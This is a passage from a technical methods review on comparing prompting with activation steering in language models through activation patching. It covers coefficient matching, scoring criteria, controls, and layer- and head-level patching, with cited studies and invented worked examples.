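where each Δ is the total change from the plain run up to that layer. Doing nothing gives an error of 1. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the single-layer methods went above 1 at the steered layer, so the steered state was further from the prompted state than the unsteered state was. In later layers the error fell below 1. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that the network partly recovers from an unnatural state and moves back toward its usual processing. The all-layer replacement did better still. From layer 10 on, it was closer to the prompted activations than equivalent prompts were to each other.

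This is one of the few direct comparisons of prompting with steering, and its result is consistent with the two converging, but it is not yet evidence of a shared mechanism. An error above 1 can come from steering strength alone. If the steered change points in the right direction but is three times as long as it should be, the relative error is 2. The all-layer replacement has a low error partly because it was trained to copy the prompted activations. Patching is also needed to test whether the remaining difference affects the output, because distance doesn't measure that.

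Comparing steering vectors is a poor way to identify the mechanism. Two methods that steer at every layer produced activations close to the prompted ones from the early middle layers on, but the vectors they added in those layers had low cosine similarity. To understand how prompting works in one layer, Heyman and Vandeputte suggest instead replacing only that layer's effect in an otherwise prompted run.

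### Setting the coefficient

After fixing the layer and positions, the researcher still has to choose the coefficient α. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proposes doing this in two steps. The researcher first finds the largest value at which the model still works normally, before its probability collapses onto a few tokens or its output stops depending on the input. Within that range, the researcher then looks for the strongest effect that keeps a measure of quality, such as cross-entropy, within a set limit. For a matched comparison, the researcher instead uses the second step to find the value that reproduces the prompted run's score.

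Two coefficients may give the same trait score. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that the expression of a trait tends to rise with the coefficient, peak, and then fall as the text breaks down. The lower coefficient is usually the better choice. Heyman and Vandeputte instead match coherence, using bisection. They start with a coefficient range of 0 to 10, test the midpoint, and keep the half that should contain the target. This works as long as coherence falls steadily as the coefficient grows.

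It also helps to record the length of the added vector, because matching the prompted behavior may require a very long one. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026), the effective function vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change in activations.

### What to score and how closely to match it

The logit margin between "perro" and "cat" equals the difference in their log probabilities, because the softmax divides both by the same total, so it is measured in nats (natural-log units). A researcher can't tell from the margin over "cat" alone whether the vector promotes Spanish specifically or Romance languages in general. Also measuring the margin over the Italian "cane" would separate these, and the margin over "gato" would test whether the run has the right animal.

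The researcher then has to decide how close the scores must be. The criteria differ in how much they leave free.

| Matching criterion | Two runs match if | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | They get the same share of words right | How strongly they prefer each answer |
| Mean margin | Their average margins are equal | Which words have large or small margins |
| Per-item margin | Their margins are equal for each word | The probabilities of all other words |
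| Divergence between distributions | They give every possible next token similar probabilities | Later tokens and the internal route |
| Judge scores | Their responses show the trait equally and are equally coherent | Content, relevance and where the trait appears |

Accuracy is the weakest of these measures. Suppose that for every word the baseline margin is −4, the prompted margin is 9 and the steered margin is 2. The prompted and steered runs both score 100%, but a margin of 9 nats means odds of about 8,100 to 1 in favor of "perro" over "cat", while 2 nats means odds of about 7 to 1.

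Suppose also that the two routes work in the same way. Each sends a "Spanish" signal through the same components, and the signal directly adds 13 nats to the margin in the prompted run and 6 in the steered run. One head carries 40% of the signal in both runs. The researcher patches that head in both directions.

| Test of the same head | Prompted route | Steered route |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the head into the baseline run | −4 + 5.2 = 1.2, "perro" wins | −4 + 2.4 = −1.6, "cat" wins |
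| Replace the head with its baseline value | 9 − 5.2 = 3.8, "perro" wins | 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, "cat" wins |

The head appears to be sufficient but not necessary for prompting, and necessary but not sufficient for steering, when judged by which word scores higher. This difference comes entirely from strength, so it is not evidence for two mechanisms. If the researcher raises the coefficient until the steered margin is also 9, both columns become identical.

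Dividing each effect by its route's total would have given 40% in both cases, but this works here because the example is linear. A real network might contain an MLP neuron that responds only to a signal above 8. That neuron would be active in the prompted run and inactive in the steered run, so the percentages would differ too. It is therefore better to match the strengths first and use percentages afterward.

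Matching the mean margin can still hide large differences between items. If two words have margins of 1 and 9 in the prompted run and 9 and 1 in the steered run, both means are 5. Steering commonly has uneven effects across items. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, every type of vector raised the average margin, but about a third of individual items moved in the wrong direction. Matching item by item avoids this problem. A single coefficient probably won't match every word, so the researcher can use one coefficient for the main analysis and check the results with a coefficient tuned for each word.

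Divergence compares the whole next-token distribution. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) · log[p(t) / q(t)]

where p and q are the probabilities that the two runs give to each token t. It would reveal that one run has Italian words just below "perro" and the other has English words. It is less sensitive to strength when both runs are already confident. If "perro" and "cat" were the only two tokens, margins of 9 and 2 would give a divergence of only 0.13 nats with the prompted run as p, or 0.71 with the steered run as p. So a small divergence is no substitute for comparing margins, and the two are best used together. The divergence between two paraphrases of the prompt gives a sensible target for what counts as small.

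Free-form behaviors such as sycophancy may have no single correct token, so researchers usually ask a judge model to score the responses. Each score covers a whole response, so it can't show whether the runs agree at the position where the researcher plans to patch. As a compromise, researchers can match the judge scores first and then compare token probabilities on a shared, teacher-forced response.

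### Selected items and unmatched side effects

If many words fail under one method, keeping only the words on which both methods succeed can bias the comparison. Suppose the prompt works for 95 words out of 100 and the vector for 40. At most 40 words remain, and they are unlikely to be typical. They probably include many words for which the baseline model was already close to answering in Spanish, so almost any intervention would be enough. A patch would then look more effective on these words than it does in general, and the two methods might look alike only because the task was easy.

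This filter could discard most of the data. Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors with default settings reached 90% of the accuracy the same model achieved with five examples in its prompt in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. Searching over the number of heads and the strength raised this to 52%. Translation out of English was among the harder cases for many models.

It is better to run the patching on all the words, report the results by margin, and state the share of failures. If some words must be filtered out, the filter should depend on something measured before either intervention, such as the baseline margin or the number of tokens in the answer.

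Even a well-matched sample does not control for the side effects of steering. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured 23 methods on their intended effect and on side effects including changes in fluency, mathematics, social bias and refusals. No activation steering method in either of the two Gemma-2 models expressed the target concept more strongly than the main prompting baseline without also causing more side effects overall. This includes Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer replacement models, which had beaten prompting on a narrower benchmark.

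Side effects can distort a patching result because patching transfers them too. A vector that makes the model less fluent may lower the logit of "cat" for reasons unrelated to Spanish, which would raise the margin. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how much each steering vector changes every other behavior as the coefficient rises, using only coefficients that leave the text intact. A researcher could measure the prompt's effects on the same behaviors and see where they differ from the vector's. For the translation task, a simple start would be to test a few unrelated prompts that the model should answer in English.

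### Behaviors that resist matching

Some behaviors may have no coefficient that works. Bas and Novak compared prompting with steering on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, using a judge model to score the responses from 0 to 100.

| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
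| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They suggest that a vector can shift a general disposition but can't supply the specific knowledge needed to imitate Marie Curie. That is plausible, but they steered only layer 15, so the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that another layer would have worked better for public figures.

The scores for personality traits seem to match well, but the steered text is less coherent and less relevant. Across all behaviors, steered responses averaged 49.3 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance. In the two models that Bas and Novak prompted, responses averaged about 88 for coherence, and 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance. These averages cover all trials. If they include the strongest coefficients in the sweep, they overstate how much steering degrades the text at the best setting. Even so, two runs can match on the trait while the responses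 in one are largely irrelevant to the question.

When steering can't reach the prompted score, the researcher can sometimes match the two runs by weakening the prompt instead. Fewer examples or a milder instruction might bring the prompted margin down from 9 to 2. This is easy for word translation but less convincing for the Marie Curie persona, because a partly successful prompt and a partly successful vector may capture different parts of it. In such cases the researcher should leave the behavior out and report the omission, because any conclusion about shared mechanisms would then apply only to behaviors that steering can reproduce.

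### Repeating the comparison

No single match is perfect, so the whole analysis should be repeated at several strengths. Using coefficients that give margins of 2, 5 and 9, each paired with a prompt of similar strength, would show whether a result depends on strength. If a head matters for both routes at every strength, then strength is unlikely to explain the result. If it matters for steering only at the highest coefficient, the cause may be an oversized vector.

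Patching between runs that use different paraphrases of the prompt shows how much a swap changes the score when only the wording differs. A swap between a prompted and a steered run should count as a failure only if it does clearly worse than swaps between paraphrases.

Repeating the analysis with independently built vectors guards against circularity. If swaps succeed with a vector taken from the prompt under study but fail with equally effective vectors from other sources, the success probably came from how the researcher built the first vector.

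## Patching layer by layer

Simply copying an activation from the steered run into the prompted run and checking whether the answer changes shows nothing. Either the two runs have the same score, so there is no difference to explain, or the patch replaces so much that its result is guaranteed.

### Swaps with nothing to change

Suppose the researcher has matched the two runs so that both prefer "perro" to "cat" by 3 nats. Copying one head's output from the steered run into the prompted run leaves the margin at 3. The two activations may do the same job, or the head may have nothing to do with translation, in which case any activation would have left the margin at 3.

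Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem when they patched between steered and unsteered runs over whole responses. They left out positions where both runs chose the same next token, because the logit difference between the two choices was zero there whatever they patched. In a matched comparison of prompting and steering, both runs choose the same next token at every position, so the researcher needs another source of contrast.

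The baseline run can provide a contrast. The researcher first damages the prompted run by replacing one of its activations with the baseline version, then tests whether patching in the steered version repairs the damage.

The alternative is to give the two routes conflicting targets, such as by prompting for Spanish and steering toward French. The prompted run outputs "perro" and the steered run outputs "chien", and the behavior score is the logit of "chien" minus the logit of "perro". If the two runs score −6 and +6, a swap that moves the prompted run to +5 has covered 11 of the 12 nats between them, and a swap that leaves it at −6 has clearly failed.

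The two runs can also translate different words. Suppose the prompted run translates "dog" into Spanish and the steered run translates "house" into French. If the prompted run answers "chien" after patching, the patch has transferred the language but not the word. Dumas and colleagues used this design with two prompted runs, and *When Meanings Meet* (2026) reuses it to follow shared concepts through the training of a multilingual model. Because the design compares a Spanish prompt with a French vector, it doesn't test the Spanish vector that matches the prompt. It therefore works best as a second experiment, after the one with the baseline run.

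### Swaps that replace everything

If the researcher copies the residual stream at every position of a layer, the rest of the recipient's run matches the donor's exactly. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove this in *Whose Effect Is It?* for pairs of inputs with the same length and aligned positions. Everything after the layer depends only on that layer's states and on things the two runs share, such as the weights and the attention mask, so copying all the states leaves no later difference between the runs.

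The steered and baseline runs meet these conditions because they have the same text. If the vector is added at layer 10, copying the steered activations at every position after that layer into the baseline run reproduces the steered margin, whatever the network or vector. Copying only the final position at the last layer also always reproduces it.

A patch can be informative only if it leaves part of the recipient run in place. The prompted run's extra tokens help meet this condition. When a researcher copies the activations at "dog →" from the prompted run into the plain run, the activations at "casa" and "libro" are not copied, so later heads cannot attend to them.

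Partial patches behave less predictably than complete ones. In one example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, two movie reviews differ only in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer. In Pythia-410m, patching both words at layers 14 and 15 gave about 120% of the total effect. A run that mixes two states can overshoot the donor run, so a score somewhat above 1 isn't necessarily a bug.

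The researcher can also copy only part of a vector, such as its component along one direction d. Let Δ be the donor's state minus the recipient's, and let w be the gradient of the behavior score with respect to the state. To first order, the effect of the patch is

e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

If several orthogonal directions span the whole space, their effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of copying the entire state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the entire state if the effects of the others sum to a negative number. Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), where copying the entire state has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and the direction at right angles to it has an effect of −0.207.

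Methods that learn the direction tend to find such cases because their training rewards a larger effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction at the last layer moved the movie-review answer three times as far as patching the whole state did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the same method to match the whole-state effect instead of maximizing the change, most of the excess disappeared. A researcher who patches a subspace between prompted and steered runs should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole state at the same position.

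### The procedure

Let B, P and S be the baseline, prompted and steered runs, and let Y be the behavior score. Let c be the patched part, such as the residual stream at the final arrow after layer 14.

1. Fix the behavior score, the baseline and the set of words in advance. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the input could change the conclusions.
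2. Run B, P and S on each word and save their activations at "dog" and "→".
3. Check the code by replacing c with itself, which must change nothing. Then copy c from S into B. Before the steering layer this must also change nothing. If the researcher steered only the final arrow, it must reproduce the full steered score from the steering layer on.
4. Copy c from P into B and calculate the transfer score.
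5. Copy c from B into P to knock out that part of the prompt's effect. If the score barely falls, there is nothing to rescue at this layer.
6. Copy c from S into P instead and calculate the rescue score.
7. Repeat step 6 with a paraphrased prompt as the donor, then with runs steered by unrelated and random vectors.
8. Exchange the roles of P and S and repeat steps 4 to 7.
9. Repeat everything at each layer.

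The two scores are

transfer score = [Y(B with c from P) − Y(B)] / [Y(P) − Y(B)]

rescue score = [Y(P with c from S) − Y(P with c from B)] / [Y(P) − Y(P with c from B)]

The transfer score is the indirect effect of c as a share of the prompt's total effect. The rescue score measures how well the steered version of c restores the effect lost when c is removed from the prompted run.

Both scores are ratios, so they become unstable when the denominator is small. Suppose the knockout lowers the margin for one word by 6 nats and the steered activation restores 5.4, a score of 0.9. For another word, the knockout lowers the margin by only 0.1, and the steered activation lowers it by a further 0.4, a score of −4. The average of the two scores is −1.55, which is far from both. Dividing the average repair by the average damage gives 2.5/3.05, or 0.82. Shih and colleagues use this second method, and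 they estimate the uncertainty by resampling the prompts 2,000 times.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The baseline margin is −4, and the prompted and steered margins are both 3. The researcher patches the residual stream at the final arrow after layer 14.

| Run | Margin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, unpatched | 3 | |
| Prompted, with c from the baseline run | 0 | 0 by definition |
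| Prompted, with c from the steered run | 2.7 | rescue 0.9 |
| Prompted, with c from a run steered by an unrelated vector | 0.3 | rescue 0.1 |
| Baseline, with c from the prompted run | −1.2 | transfer 0.4 |

The knockout lowers the margin by 3 nats, from 3 to 0. The margin doesn't fall to −4 because heads after layer 14 can still read "casa" and "libro" and restore some of the preference for Spanish. Patching in the steered activation recovers 2.7 of the 3 nats, a rescue score of 2.7/3 = 0.9. An unrelated vector of the same length recovers 0.3 nats, so very little of the rescue comes from simply adding a large vector.

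Copying the prompted activation into the baseline run raises the margin from −4 to −1.2. This closes 2.8 nats of the 7-nat gap between the baseline and prompted runs, or 0.4 of it.

### The reverse direction

The reverse rescue test knocks out the steered run and repairs it with the prompted activation. If the researcher steered only the final arrow, this test takes no extra work. Replacing that position with its baseline state removes the vector's entire effect, so the damaged steered run is the same as the baseline run, and repairing it is the same as copying the prompted activation into the baseline run. With matched margins, the reverse rescue score therefore equals the transfer score, which is 0.4 in the example. If the vector enters at several positions, the two scores can differ, and the researcher has to measure both.

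The steered state works well in the prompted run (0.9), but the prompted state works poorly in the plain run (0.4). The most likely explanation is that the prompted state is still incomplete at layer 14, because later heads in the prompted run can still collect information from the examples. The steered state must already contain everything needed for Spanish by then, since later layers of the steered run have no other source for it. If this is right, the transfer score should rise at later layers, as the prompted run finishes collecting this information.

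The asymmetry may last longer if the instruction arrives in two halves, as in the toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda. The prompted state at the arrow might contain only "Spanish", and the plain run never supplies the other half, whereas the steered state would contain both halves.

The opposite asymmetry would be stronger evidence against a shared mechanism. If the prompted state works in the plain run but the steered state fails in the prompted run, the prompted state is complete and the steered state depends on something the prompt disturbs. For example, the steered state might work only if later heads attend to "dog", while in the prompted run those heads attend to "casa". An oversized vector could also cause the failure, and repeating the test at a lower strength would show whether it did.

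### Reading the curves

When each score is plotted against depth, the curve for the whole residual stream at the final arrow can rise even if the two routes have not merged. Once later layers have stopped collecting information from other positions, the state at the arrow alone determines the answer. The patch then replaces almost everything the answer depends on, so swaps in both directions succeed whether or not the two routes work alike. A low score therefore rules out merging at that position by that depth, but a high score shows only that merging is possible.

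A stricter test copies what a layer adds and leaves the rest of the recipient's stream alone:

h_ℓ ← h_(ℓ−1) of the recipient + (h_ℓ − h_(ℓ−1)) of the donor

The recipient combines the donor's update with its own earlier state, which should work only if the donor's layer was performing the same function as the recipient's. A single layer's update may have too small an effect to measure, so the researcher can replace the updates of several neighboring layers together. These are invented rescue scores for a 28-layer model steered at layer 10, with a floor of about 0.1 and a ceiling of about 0.9.

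| Pattern | Layers 11–14 | Layers 15–18 | Layers 19–22 | Layers 23–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early merging | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Late merging | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| No merging | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the two runs merge early, the steered run soon reaches a state that later layers process like the prompted one, and those layers add much the same thing in both runs. If they merge late, most of the computation happens separately and the runs become similar only near the output.

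The last column of the table is the least useful, because both routes must eventually raise the logit of "perro" even if they share nothing else. Updates that raise it directly can partly replace each other, so in practice it may be hard to tell routes that merge late from routes that never merge.

Real curves will probably be less clear-cut. A score that stays near 0.5 from layer 15 on could mean that the routes share half of their computation for every word, or all of it for half of the words. The scores for individual words would show which. Other layers can also compensate for a removed update, making it look less important than it was.

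A sweep also involves many tests, so some layers will stand out by chance. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) corrects its significance tests for the number of layers when it patches the final prompt token of a 36-layer model between runs on 197 pairs of original and altered images.

### Ceilings and floors

Swaps between paraphrases of the prompt set a ceiling for the rescue score. If these swaps score 0.95, the 0.9 in the worked example is close to the best one can expect. With a floor of 0.1, it is 0.8 above the floor out of a possible 0.85, or about 94%. If the paraphrase swaps score only 0.6 at some layer, a steered score of 0.55 there is no evidence of a separate mechanism.

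*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a ceiling of this kind to compare inputs from different frequency bands. It patches the residual stream at the prediction position and counts how often the output matches the donor's target. For models with at least 160 million parameters, the match rate was at least 94% for swaps between bands and at most 0.4 percentage points higher for swaps within a band. In a sweep over layers with donors from the same band, the rate was zero at layers 0 to 2 and between 92% and 98% at the best layer, roughly the model's accuracy without a patch.

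Same-band swaps are a good comparison, but the high rates are weaker evidence than they look, because a patch that amounts to a complete cut would also match the unpatched accuracy. At a late enough layer, the activation at the prediction position already determines the answer, so inputs from any two bands would pass the test.

The floor needs more than one kind of control. A random vector of the same length tests whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. A vector for another task, such as producing antonyms, is a harder test because it points in a direction the model uses. In one of the two models that Shih and colleagues steered, another task's vector helped the target answer at least as much as the task's own vector, while a random vector did much less. A researcher with only the random control would have concluded that the steering was specific to the task.

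Floors can also be too high by accident. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, compared two training checkpoints of the same model on questions with a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer is B". Both checkpoints read the same prompt, and neither was steered. Exchanging the attention patterns of six middle layers moved the hint's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, in both directions. The researchers also exchanged random sets of six layers as a control. In one of the two model families, some of these sets moved the effect 63% to 74% of the way, as far as the middle layers did.

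The random sets that worked happened to include layer 17, which contains an important head. For each family, Gupta and colleagues then drew 20 new sets that avoided the layers they already knew to matter, and none moved the effect by as much as 30%. This was a reasonable repair, and they fixed the new rule before running it. But the first control had shown that the difference can also act through layer 17. If the floor in a prompted–steered sweep is surprisingly high, it is worth examining why before replacing the random sets that produced it.

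### When later layers overwrite the patch

A patch at one layer changes the state once, but later layers can still read the recipient's own text. Suppose the researcher copies a French steered state into the final arrow of a Spanish prompt after layer 12, and the prompt contains examples such as "house → casa". The heads in layer 13 compute their queries from the French state, but they can still read "casa" and "libro" and write Spanish back into the residual stream. The model may still answer "perro" even though the later layers could have used the French state.

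Overwriting has a different effect when both routes aim at Spanish. Later heads also compensate for the knockout, so the margin hardly falls, and the rescue score, which divides by that fall, has a denominator close to zero. The plain run doesn't have this problem because it contains no examples for the heads to read. This is another reason the two directions can disagree at early layers.

How long the danger lasts depends on how long the model keeps using its prompt. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, measured this for whole-sentence translation between English and French. They blocked all attention to the prompt's examples from a chosen layer onward and checked the translation quality. When they blocked from an early layer, the model could barely translate. As they moved the starting layer up, quality rose steeply in the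 middle of the network and then leveled off, which means the model no longer needed the examples. Quality leveled off between layers 13 and 18 in Llama 7B and around layer 25 in GPT-Neo 2.7B; both models have 32 layers.

A sweep comparing prompted and steered runs could include the same measurement. If a swap fails at a layer before the leveling-off point, later heads may just have overwritten the patch, an explanation that mostly doesn't apply after that point. Blocking the final arrow's attention to the examples in layers after the patch would prevent the overwriting directly, but it would also increase the attention weight on every remaining token.

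Sia and colleagues also found that the models still depended on the source sentence many layers after they had stopped depending on the examples. So if a swap at the arrow fails, the researcher should also patch "dog".

The other common remedy is to patch the same position at every later layer too, so that nothing can overwrite the patch. At the final arrow, this includes the last layer, so the patch only measures the donor's total effect and can't show that two routes merge. The total effect is still a sensible reference, and Shih and colleagues use it that way when they report that a one-layer patch between two prompted runs achieved less than 2% of it.

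One of two ways to keep the repeated patch partial is to stop before the final layer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* patches four ranges of layers, and only the last range reaches the output.

The other is to patch an earlier position, as Dumas and colleagues did in a second experiment. They ran Llama 2 7B on a prompt for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. At the last token of the French word, they inserted the state for "book", averaged over prompts in several source languages, at one layer and all later ones. They left the final position unpatched, so the new word could reach it only through attention. The model output the Chinese word for "book" when the patch began at layer 15 or earlier, but still output the word for "lemon" when it began later, so attention had evidently already carried the original word to the final position by then. The same design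 would suit a steered run that adds the vector at "dog".

### The closest published experiments

No published study appears to have done the complete sweep, swapping activations in both directions at every layer between a prompted run and a behaviorally matched steered run, with a ceiling and a floor. Shih and colleagues compare a prompt's activation with a steering vector at a single layer per model. Heyman and Vandeputte measure distances between activations layer by layer but don't patch them.

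Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, come closest to a layer sweep with patching. (Fan Cheng is not the Cheng of the refusal study.) They compare pairs of prompts that present the same text or image with different questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and look for a simple rule that turns the model's state under the first question into its state under the second. They used three language models and three vision-language models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, with six datasets.

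At each layer, they took the residual stream at the last input token and fitted five kinds of map, each more flexible than the one before.

| Map | What it can do to the states |
|---|---|
| Translation | Add the same vector to every state |
| Rigid map with uniform scaling | Also rotate, reflect and resize the whole set of states |
| Rigid map with axis-wise scaling | Also stretch each axis by its own amount |
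| Affine map | Apply any linear mixing of dimensions, plus a constant vector |
| Nonlinear map | Apply a small neural network |

The translation map matters most here because its best fit is a difference-in-means steering vector with a coefficient of 1. The experiment therefore tests how well adding a fixed vector can replace changing the instruction, although the vector is computed from the same prompts whose effect it has to reproduce.

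On held-out texts and images, translation accounted for the largest share of the change in activations, especially in early layers. The more flexible maps contributed mainly in the middle and late layers.

To test how each map affects the answer, they ran the model with the first question, replaced the final token's state at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model answer. For reference, they also patched in the actual state from the second question. Translation alone moved the answers considerably toward those for the second question, and each more flexible map came closer to the reference.

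Their published examples show what translation misses. The first question was "Are there people in this image?" and the second was "How many people are in this image?"

| Model and layer | Translation gives the same answer as the direct patch | Affine map gives the same answer as the direct patch |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, layer 22 of 28 | 4 of 7 images | 7 of 7 images |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, layer 27 of 36 | 0 of 5 images | 5 of 5 images |

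With the translated state, Qwen3-VL still said there were people in the image, whereas with the affine map it counted them. The percentages mean little because they come from a dozen selected examples, but the type of failure is informative.

This is even clearer when the first question is "What is the capital of France?" In LLaVA-OneVision, translation replaced "Paris" with a number, so it transferred the task of counting, but the number was "two" whatever the image showed. Rotating and rescaling the states was enough to get mostly sensible counts. The information about each image must therefore have been present in the original state, in directions that the later layers don't use when they count. Translation couldn't move that information into the right directions because it adds the same vector to every state.

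There is a simple geometric reason for this. Adding b to two states leaves the difference between them unchanged:

(x₁ + b) − (x₂ + b) = x₁ − x₂

Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that a question about emotion brings the representations of texts with the same emotion closer together, particularly in the later layers. A fixed vector can't do that at the layer where it is added, because it shifts every text equally. If later layers depend on this grouping, steered and prompted states won't be interchangeable at the steering layer, whatever the coefficient. The states could still converge in later layers, which can do more than add a constant and may rebuild the groups. Cheng and Kriegeskorte didn't test that, since they patched only one layer at a time and looked only at the final answer.

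For "dog" and "perro", this predicts that a vector will carry the language better than it carries anything that varies from word to word. The prediction is easy to check with conflicting words.

The same study is also a reason to measure the paraphrase ceiling at every layer. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted maps to reworded versions of the second question and tested them on the original wording. In Llama-3-8B, these maps did almost as well as maps fitted to the original, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, they came close mainly in the deeper layers, so a steered state that fails to replace a prompted one at an early layer of that model may do no worse than a paraphrase would.

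## Patching heads, MLP layers and circuits

A layer sweep might show that the prompted and steered runs become interchangeable by layer 18, but not which heads and MLP layers cause this. To find out, a researcher patches single components, then groups of them, then the connections between them.

### One component at a time

The researcher records the output of one head or MLP layer at the final arrow in the baseline, prompted and steered runs. Swapping only that output between runs gives transfer and rescue scores for that component. The rest of the recipient run proceeds as usual, so the scores include the effects of later components responding to the swap.

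Only components after the steering layer allow a meaningful comparison. Suppose the vector is added after layer 10, and a head in layer 8 of the prompted run collects "Spanish" from "casa" and "libro". In the steered run, that head still has its baseline output. Copying this output into the prompted run only ablates the head, so the rescue score is zero by definition. The added vector replaces the head's contribution in the steered run. The two routes therefore enter the network differently, but they may still use the same components later.

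Todd and colleagues searched only heads, but MLP layers may turn the information that heads collect into "perro". In Cheng and colleagues' refusal study, MLP layers received between 47% and 57% of the most important connections in every circuit, more than any other type of component.

Patching a single head often has too small an effect to measure, especially if several heads perform the same function. Patching them as a group helps, but a larger patch also transfers more of the donor run's answer, so it needs better controls.

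### Groups of heads and their controls

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) patched groups of heads between prompted runs with different numbers of examples. Each example is three arbitrary words in the pattern ABA ("sun tree sun") or ABB ("sun tree tree"), and the model must complete a new one. Earlier research had found three groups of heads for this task. Abstraction heads convert words into variables such as A and B, induction heads predict which variable comes next, and retrieval heads fetch the matching word.

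The donor prompt had ten examples, and the recipient had one or none. The table shows how often Gemma 2-2B then completed the ABA pattern correctly.

| Heads patched from the ten-example run | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| Abstraction | 19.5% | not possible |
| Induction | 70.5% | 31.0% |
| Induction, from a donor with different words | 54.0% | 23.0% |
| Retrieval | 67.0% | 17.5% |
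| All available groups | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 9.0% | 0.5% |

One of the two controls patches random heads, equal in number to the heads being tested, to check whether any patch of that size would help. The random heads didn't help here, but in Llama 3.1-8B they raised one-example accuracy from 59.5% to 66.5%, so the real patches in that model should be compared with 66.5%.

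The donor with different words follows the same rule but shares no words with the recipient, so any improvement that remains must come from information that doesn't depend on the particular words. In Llama, this donor did as well as the matched one when the recipient had one ABA example (83% each). In Qwen 3-4B, it kept only about half of the improvement, so the induction heads there seem to carry the rule mixed with word-specific information.

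Both controls are easy to apply when comparing prompting and steering. The random heads should come from layers after the steering layer, since earlier heads have the same activations in the steered and baseline runs. For the second control, the researcher can knock out the heads in the prompted run on "dog", then patch in the same heads' activations from a steered run on "house". If the margin for "perro" recovers, the heads carry "Spanish" and not just one Spanish word.

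Wessel also steered the model by inserting a function vector into layer 12 at the last position of prompts with no examples. The vector was built from the outputs of 29 heads that mattered in ten-example prompts and scaled to 25 times its original size. Wessel then set the outputs of one group of heads to zero during steering.

| Run with no examples | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.0% | 11.0% |
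| Steered | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| Steered, induction heads off | 65.0% | 89.0% |
| Steered, retrieval heads off | 13.0% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.0% | 0.5% |

This is one of the few experiments to take components found in prompted runs and test them in a steered run. The steering vector replaces most of what the induction heads do, then depends on the same retrieval heads as the prompt. We would expect this if the prompted and steered computations merge after the induction heads and before the retrieval heads.

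This evidence isn't conclusive, however. Every correct answer is a word from the query, so any mechanism that produces it probably needs heads that copy words. The retrieval heads could be general-purpose copying heads, which even unrelated mechanisms would share. Turning the same heads off on a different task that also involves copying would help test this.

### Lists of important heads

An approach that takes less compute is to rank the heads for each route separately and compare the lists. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) did this for two kinds of prompt, examples and short instructions, on about 50 simple tasks, including English-to-Spanish translation.

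They scored each head as Todd and colleagues did, by how much its average output raised the probability of the correct answer in an uninformative prompt. When the task was given through examples, the uninformative prompt again had shuffled answers. For tasks given through instructions, they replaced the real instructions with three kinds of text of similar length and probability: random token sequences, unrelated sentences from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks.

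The top-20 lists of heads for the two formats shared 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, with the same counts in the instruction-tuned versions. Two random lists of 20 would share about 0.6 heads in the smaller model (672 heads) and 0.4 in the larger (1,024 heads). The overlap is therefore more than ten times that expected by chance, though most of the heads differ. The shared heads tended to be in later layers, where their average outputs under the two formats were also more similar.

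Davidson and colleagues then built function vectors from two mixtures: heads selected with instructions, using their outputs on example prompts, and heads selected with examples, using their outputs on instruction prompts. Both mixtures worked less well than the matched versions, though the first usually lowered accuracy less than the second. Replacing the selected heads with unrelated or low-scoring ones lowered accuracy to the unsteered level or below.

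They conclude that following instructions uses heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, while the heads that matter most for examples are less useful for instructions. Their evidence is how much each set of heads matters under each format, given here for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percentage points of probability for a typical head.

| Heads selected with | Effect with examples | Effect with instructions |
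|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

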